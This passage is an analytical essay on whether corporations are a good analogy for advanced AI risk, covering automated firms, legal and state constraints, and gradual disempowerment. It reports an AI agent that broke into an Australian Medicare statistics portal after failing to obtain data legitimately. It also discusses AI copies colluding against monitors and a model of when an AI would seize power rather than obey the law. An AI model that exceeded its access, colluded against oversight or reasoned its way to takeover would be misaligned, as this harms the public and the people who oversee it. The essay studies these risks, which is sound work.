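Franchising lets a corporation copy its routines, but not the judgment of its best people. A fast-food chain can open thousands of nearly identical restaurants, each with new staff, because it has simplified its procedures until ordinary employees can follow them. The restaurants don't reproduce the head office that invented the menu, chose the sites and negotiated with suppliers, and a franchisee can't found a rival chain of the same quality just by running a branch well.

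Branwen goes further and writes that the average corporation seems little more efficient than one of fifty years ago, particularly if gains from new technology are left out. Leaving them out matters a lot, because companies constantly copy technology from each other. Still, the narrower claim about judgment passes the test for a disanalogy, because it holds for the largest companies and not for software. It also helps explain why a brilliantly run company doesn't keep multiplying until it owns everything.

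### Can a corporation outgrow humanity?

One reply to Grace is that, given these limits, a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million workers, or roughly one person in four thousand. Those workers only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. But AI developers may keep building more capable systems until some of those systems could overpower everyone. Developers have reasons to continue, because some goals, such as preventing all disease, are very hard, and competition makes other goals harder. For example, a political campaign whose opponent uses AI to place advertisements needs a better AI to win.

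This reply supplies the kind of premise that Grace asked for, but it changes the argument. Her version of the basic case was about systems somewhat more capable than the best human. The new version is about where development will eventually lead, so it depends on a longer forecast and leaves people more time to adapt.

A small group can be dangerous. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, who had much better weapons than their opponents. Companies rarely have such an advantage over the rest of the world, because they draw on the same technology as everyone else. Grace makes a similar point about AI, arguing that someone twice as clever as other people gets a larger share of the technology society already has, rather than technology that is twice as good. A slightly superhuman AI would face that limit too, unless many copies could together do the research of a whole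 society.

Benthall disputes the assumption that organizations can't improve their own intelligence. He argues that we should judge an organization only by skills that matter to its goals, so a company's inability to compose music is irrelevant. Organizations hire analysts and buy software to make better decisions. Those that can raise money can also buy computing power and fund AI research, and in that sense they already work on improving their own intelligence.

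Commenters on his post replied that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns. One answered that organizations rule the world anyway. Diminishing returns also do not rule out growth. However, the route Benthall describes depends on AI. An organization that improves its thinking by hiring people soon meets the limits in the table above. If it builds better AI instead, it escapes those limits only by becoming more like an advanced AI. Benthall has found a real flaw in the claim that corporations can't outgrow humanity, but his argument gives little reason to worry less about AI.

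Grace questions the size of the gap, arguing that we should compare an AI agent with people who have AI tools, not with people working unaided. An AI artist of late 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using the image generators of late 2022. She accepts that an agent has some advantage, because using one's own abilities is smoother than using a tool, but she thinks this matters most for brief, frequent tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic may save someone money on groceries, but it matters less for a large investment, when anyone can take the time to find a calculator.

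Her point is strongest where a person adds something the tool lacks. A commenter on her paper objected that if AI is better than humans, two AIs should beat a human working with an AI, and in fast work the human becomes the slow step in Amdahl's formula. Human judgment could also add less as the tools improve, since a person who cannot tell whether the tool's advice is good only passes it on.

Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, forks are already about as good as they can be, and the weather is too chaotic to predict very far ahead. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall but considers the question open. AlphaGo showed that there was room in Go, a game that people had studied for centuries. Taking power from people is also a contest, and being somewhat better than the opponent may be enough to win,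 so the limits on tasks like forecasting are not very reassuring.

### The automated firm

The limits discussed so far come mostly from human minds. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a firm without those limits, staffed by AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and gives only a 25 percent chance that it roughly describes how automated firms will work.

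Patel's firm begins by copying its workers. Google could run a million copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every product. The firm could then merge what the copies learn into a central model, whereas a human chief executive has to rely on summaries and meetings.

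It could also scale up whichever role mattered most. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central decision-maker, which could simulate how regulators would respond to a merger and compare a thousand alternatives. Finally, such firms could evolve, because a successful one could start others with the same skills and culture. This would remove the obstacle to replication that Branwen describes.

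Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, which limits how much copying can improve the best one. If the scores of their ideas had a correlation of 0.9 in the earlier model, the best of a thousand ideas would score about 120, no better than the best of four independent ones. More copies would let the firm do more work, but better strategy would require more varied models, longer thought or a more capable model. The firm might have all of these, and a more capable central model could also recognize good ideas that human managers would reject.

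Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily absorb the economy. Firms grow when organizing work internally is cheaper than buying it on the market, and AI should make internal coordination much cheaper. But a firm's plans can lose touch with reality, and internal planning can't replace profits and losses as a check on them. Profits and losses only show whether customers will pay, so a firm can pass this check even if its growing power isn't good for anyone else.

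He also claims that copies would have no principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims instead of their own. That holds among the copies only if they all want the same thing, and even then they may not want what the owners want. Patel expects the problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". If the managers were misaligned, their perfect coordination would make the firm harder to control as well as more efficient.

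No company works like this yet, but corporations are already more than groups of human minds. Branwen points out that technology companies routinely use software to solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as managing a fleet of cars or running a data center efficiently.

Automating only some of the work has a limited effect on speed. If half of a project's time went on tasks that AI could do instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, by Amdahl's law. People would still set the pace by choosing what to build and judging the result, so a company in a hurry would have a strong reason to automate those jobs next.

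## Law, markets and states

A company with obedient staff and fast machines would still have to deal with courts, competitors and governments. Yudkowsky listed this among the differences between corporations and advanced AI, since a corporation operates among organizations at least as powerful as itself that can punish it. A sufficiently advanced AI might have no equals or superiors.

### How the constraints work

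Under liability law, a court orders a company that has harmed someone to pay for the damage, and officials can seize its bank accounts and buildings if it refuses. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and its shareholders normally owe nothing beyond what they invested, so liability is weakest against the largest harms. For example, if a firm with $1 billion in assets takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 million.

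When a corporation is fined, its shareholders bear the loss even though its managers make the decisions, so courts also punish some managers directly. In 2006 a US judge sentenced Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, to 24 years in prison, and he served about twelve. In cases like this, prosecutors must find the person responsible and usually prove what that person knew or intended.

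A state can also break up or dissolve a company. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Markets can destroy a company faster. Clients left Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, after prosecutors charged it in 2002, and little of the firm remained when the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later.

Customers can leave only if there is a competitor, and they will want to leave only if they notice the harm and care about it. Smokers kept buying cigarettes, and people who buy steel may not care whether the mill pollutes the air for those living downwind. Competitors are a more general check, since they take business from a badly run company and have an incentive to report a dominant one to regulators.

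The state backs all of this with force. If a company ignores a court, police can enter its headquarters, and almost no company today has an army that could keep them out.

### The English East India Company

The English East India Company did have an army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where some 20 million people lived. By 1803 it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, more than the British army had.

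Few of the usual constraints applied to the East India Company in Bengal. It was the government there, and its subjects could not take their business elsewhere. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed somewhere between one and ten million people, and the company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, its governor, reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768. The House of Commons later impeached Hastings for his conduct in India, but the trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and he was acquitted.

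The British state took over the East India Company's powers piece by piece. In 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and gave it a new governing council in Bengal. In 1784 a government board began supervising its political and military affairs. Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. Many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the next year the Crown took over its territory and its army. The company then existed in little more than name until it dissolved in 1874.

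Parliament ended the East India Company's rule of Bengal in 1858, 93 years after it began. It could do so because the company's directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London, and because its charter came up for renewal every twenty years. The company's army in India could do little to protect it from Parliament. The case supports the claim that states can control even the most powerful corporations, but it gives no reason to expect them to do so before millions of people have died. Control of Bengal's government also passed to a stronger organization, the British state, rather than to the people of Bengal.

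### The record of governments

Comparing AI only with corporations is a selective way to judge how dangerous powerful organizations are, because governments supervise corporations. Governments are the most powerful human organizations, and no higher authority supervises them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, but governments themselves had built up about 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s and still have around 12,000.

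Grace could answer that the basic case also proves too much about governments, since they have not destroyed the world either. But her objection works only if the conclusion is clearly false, and the conclusion about governments is not. Many sensible people think that a nuclear war could end civilization and that luck has helped to prevent one. Several governments have also killed millions of their own subjects.

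The record of governments is partly reassuring, since none has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Other governments resist an aggressive one, and every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. These restraints are much looser than those on a company, and closer to those an AI system would face if it had become too powerful for any court to control.

### AI systems inside the system

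A sceptic can reply that AI systems, like corporations, will be subject to the law and face rivals from the start, including other AI systems. Grace imagines AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share "within broad legality". In this scenario, people buy too much from Amazon and wonder about it, but killing everyone never seems the best way to increase sales. Such systems might own no property, have no vote and receive no wages, and people might refuse to trust them. If the money from their work goes to their owners, as Grace thinks plausible, it is not obvious how the systems would build up power of their own.

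This reply depends on how much an AI system can achieve lawfully compared with its chance of seizing power. In a simple model, the system can achieve a fraction *s* of its aims lawfully, all of them by seizing power, and none if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is *p*, it does better on average by breaking the law only when *p* is greater than *s*. A system that can achieve 90 percent of its aims by selling things does better obeying the law unless it is over 90 percent sure of winning, while one that can achieve only 1 percent lawfully does better rebelling even at quite poor odds. In this model, corporations have been safe because *p* is close to zero for all of them and many can achieve much of what they want lawfully. For AI systems, *p* may rise as they become more capable.

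The risk of an AI takeover need not rise as AI systems improve, because the rest of the world improves too. A soldier with modern weapons could defeat far more unarmed people than one with a sword, but no soldier today can take over a country alone, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. People who attempt coups must secretly persuade many others to join them, and many coups fail for that reason. Similarly, people could use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. How well this works depends largely on whether the systems would collude, which copies of one model might find easier than army officers do. Making AI systems more cooperative could therefore make the world either safer or more dangerous. If one system improved very quickly, neither people nor rival systems might have time to catch up.

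### Legal entities for AI agents

Courts can't punish an AI system unless they can work out which system did what. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a man who lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and hire cheap agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to his house because it has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to owning the one that approved the connection.

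A corporation's acts can usually be traced to people who signed, ordered or approved them. Arbel and colleagues argue that the acts of AI agents need to be traced both to a human who should answer for them and to a lasting agent with goals of its own, so that any penalty applies to the right agent. To do both, they propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate, which its AI manager could share with subordinate agents in limited form.

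A court could use the certificate to identify the human owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The scheme would also rely on the A-corp's property. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so an AI manager would guard the A-corp's assets and share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control with agents that had other goals would waste their resources and fail. Each survivor would behave like a single agent with consistent goals and would obey the law to avoid losing its assets, even if none of its AI systems cared about the law.

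This would bring AI systems much closer to the position of corporations, but only those that act through an A-corp. An agent would need a certificate to take out a loan, but it could break into a server without one, and if it stole computing power, a court would have no account to freeze. Seizure also deters an agent only while *p* is low. The proposal also has an awkward relation to the basic case, whose first step is that AI systems will be goal-directed, because Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become coherent agents with their own wealth. Grace's reassurance partly depended on AI systems having no property.

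### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how these constraints work on an AI agent today. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, 2026, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

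| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| November 10 | The government announces plans for new rules | 144 |

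OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to find and disclose the breach, which the government then confirmed in a few days. OpenAI discovered it only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and then took about four more weeks to email an inbox meant for tips from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response.

A human hacker could also have broken in within an hour. But when a company's employees break into a government server, those employees know about it. In this case, it seems nobody at OpenAI knew for weeks, so even a quick regulator could not have learned of it from the staff. The agent was easy to trace to its owner once OpenAI admitted responsibility, but a less forthcoming company might have said nothing.

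Punishment is uncertain even when everyone knows whose agent carried out the attack. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect criminal cases over such attacks to face an extremely high burden of proof, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that their makers designed them to break in. One security executive compared the makers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach.

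Australia now wants to close this gap. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents rapidly. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" crime for companies whose models do harm that reasonable steps would have stopped. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The legislation is due in 2027, which is a reasonable pace for an incident that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called minor in its direct effects, but too slow to stop an agent that could do something irreversible in an hour.

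### When institutions stop needing people

So far, the states and markets that restrain AI systems have been made up of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when AI systems do most of the work in states and markets too. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as these stop needing human work. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

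Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. People have explicit influence when they deliberately try to steer an institution by voting, striking or boycotting. They have implicit influence because institutions can't run without them. Businesses mostly make things that people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their work. According to the paper, US consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and labor's share of GDP has been around 60 percent for over a century.

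By a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits come to roughly half of US gross domestic income. The 60 percent figure is higher because it also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as labor income, so the ten-point difference does not mean that labor's share has fallen. Neither figure measures how much of any decline is due to AI.

States depend on people in similar ways. Most governments rely on taxes from citizens' work, so they have reason to educate citizens and keep them productive. If most revenue came from taxes on AI profits, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with an automated army would not have to worry about such refusals, just as a company staffed by obedient AI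 systems would not have to worry about leaks.

Competition helps to restrain corporations, but it would also speed up the transfer of decisions from people to AI. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets faster AI systems make them, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Institutions also cannot be relied on to correct one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more of it, much as tobacco companies used their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

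### Two robot companies

Customers restrain a company only if they are people or ultimately sell to people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each selling to the other. To take invented numbers, suppose a robot mines enough for 10 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a robot takes 5 tonnes. One robot then yields enough steel to build two, those two yield enough for four, and after thirty rounds there are more than a billion. If building a robot took 11 tonnes instead, the two companies would shrink to nothing.

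In the growing version, both companies look healthy. Each has a satisfied customer, and official statistics would record rapid growth because new robots count as investment. This could happen even if no person wanted what the companies produced. A court could still seize the steel and a government could shut the mines, but the government would be reluctant to do so if taxes on the two companies funded most of its budget.

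Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies sell to people and later ones sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end in a person who wants something. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop but would have little reason to. As an example of an accident, he mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. A long chain could also drift away from what the original customers wanted. If each of a hundred companies served 99 percent of the purposes of the one before it, the last would serve only about 37 percent of the original purposes.

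### Ownership, votes and redistribution

Alexander made much of the case against *Gradual Disempowerment* years before it appeared. Even when companies own shares in other companies, he expects the chain of owners to end in human beings. Governments or charities could give every citizen some shares. Grace's point that the proceeds of AI work may go to human owners supports the same conclusion. People who own the machines can buy things without wages and vote without jobs. Retired people already live this way in many rich countries, and politicians tend to take their interests into account.

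Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might become richer through shares or a basic income while their portion of economic power shrank. They object mainly that redistribution moves the problem to the state. Citizens who live on government payments can't threaten to withhold their taxes, and the government can threaten to cut off their income. Shares are a little better because their owners have a legal right to them, but courts and police have to enforce that right. Alexander himself thought handing out shares would be a really good outcome only for a while, since people would still have to make the companies' goals safe.

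Norway makes the comparison with oil states less gloomy. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it puts most of the money into a public fund while still taxing its citizens heavily. Norway still needs its people's work, so its example can't show that democracy would survive full automation. But it does suggest that the order of events matters. People would probably find it easier to keep votes and shares they had secured while the state still needed them than to win new ones afterwards.
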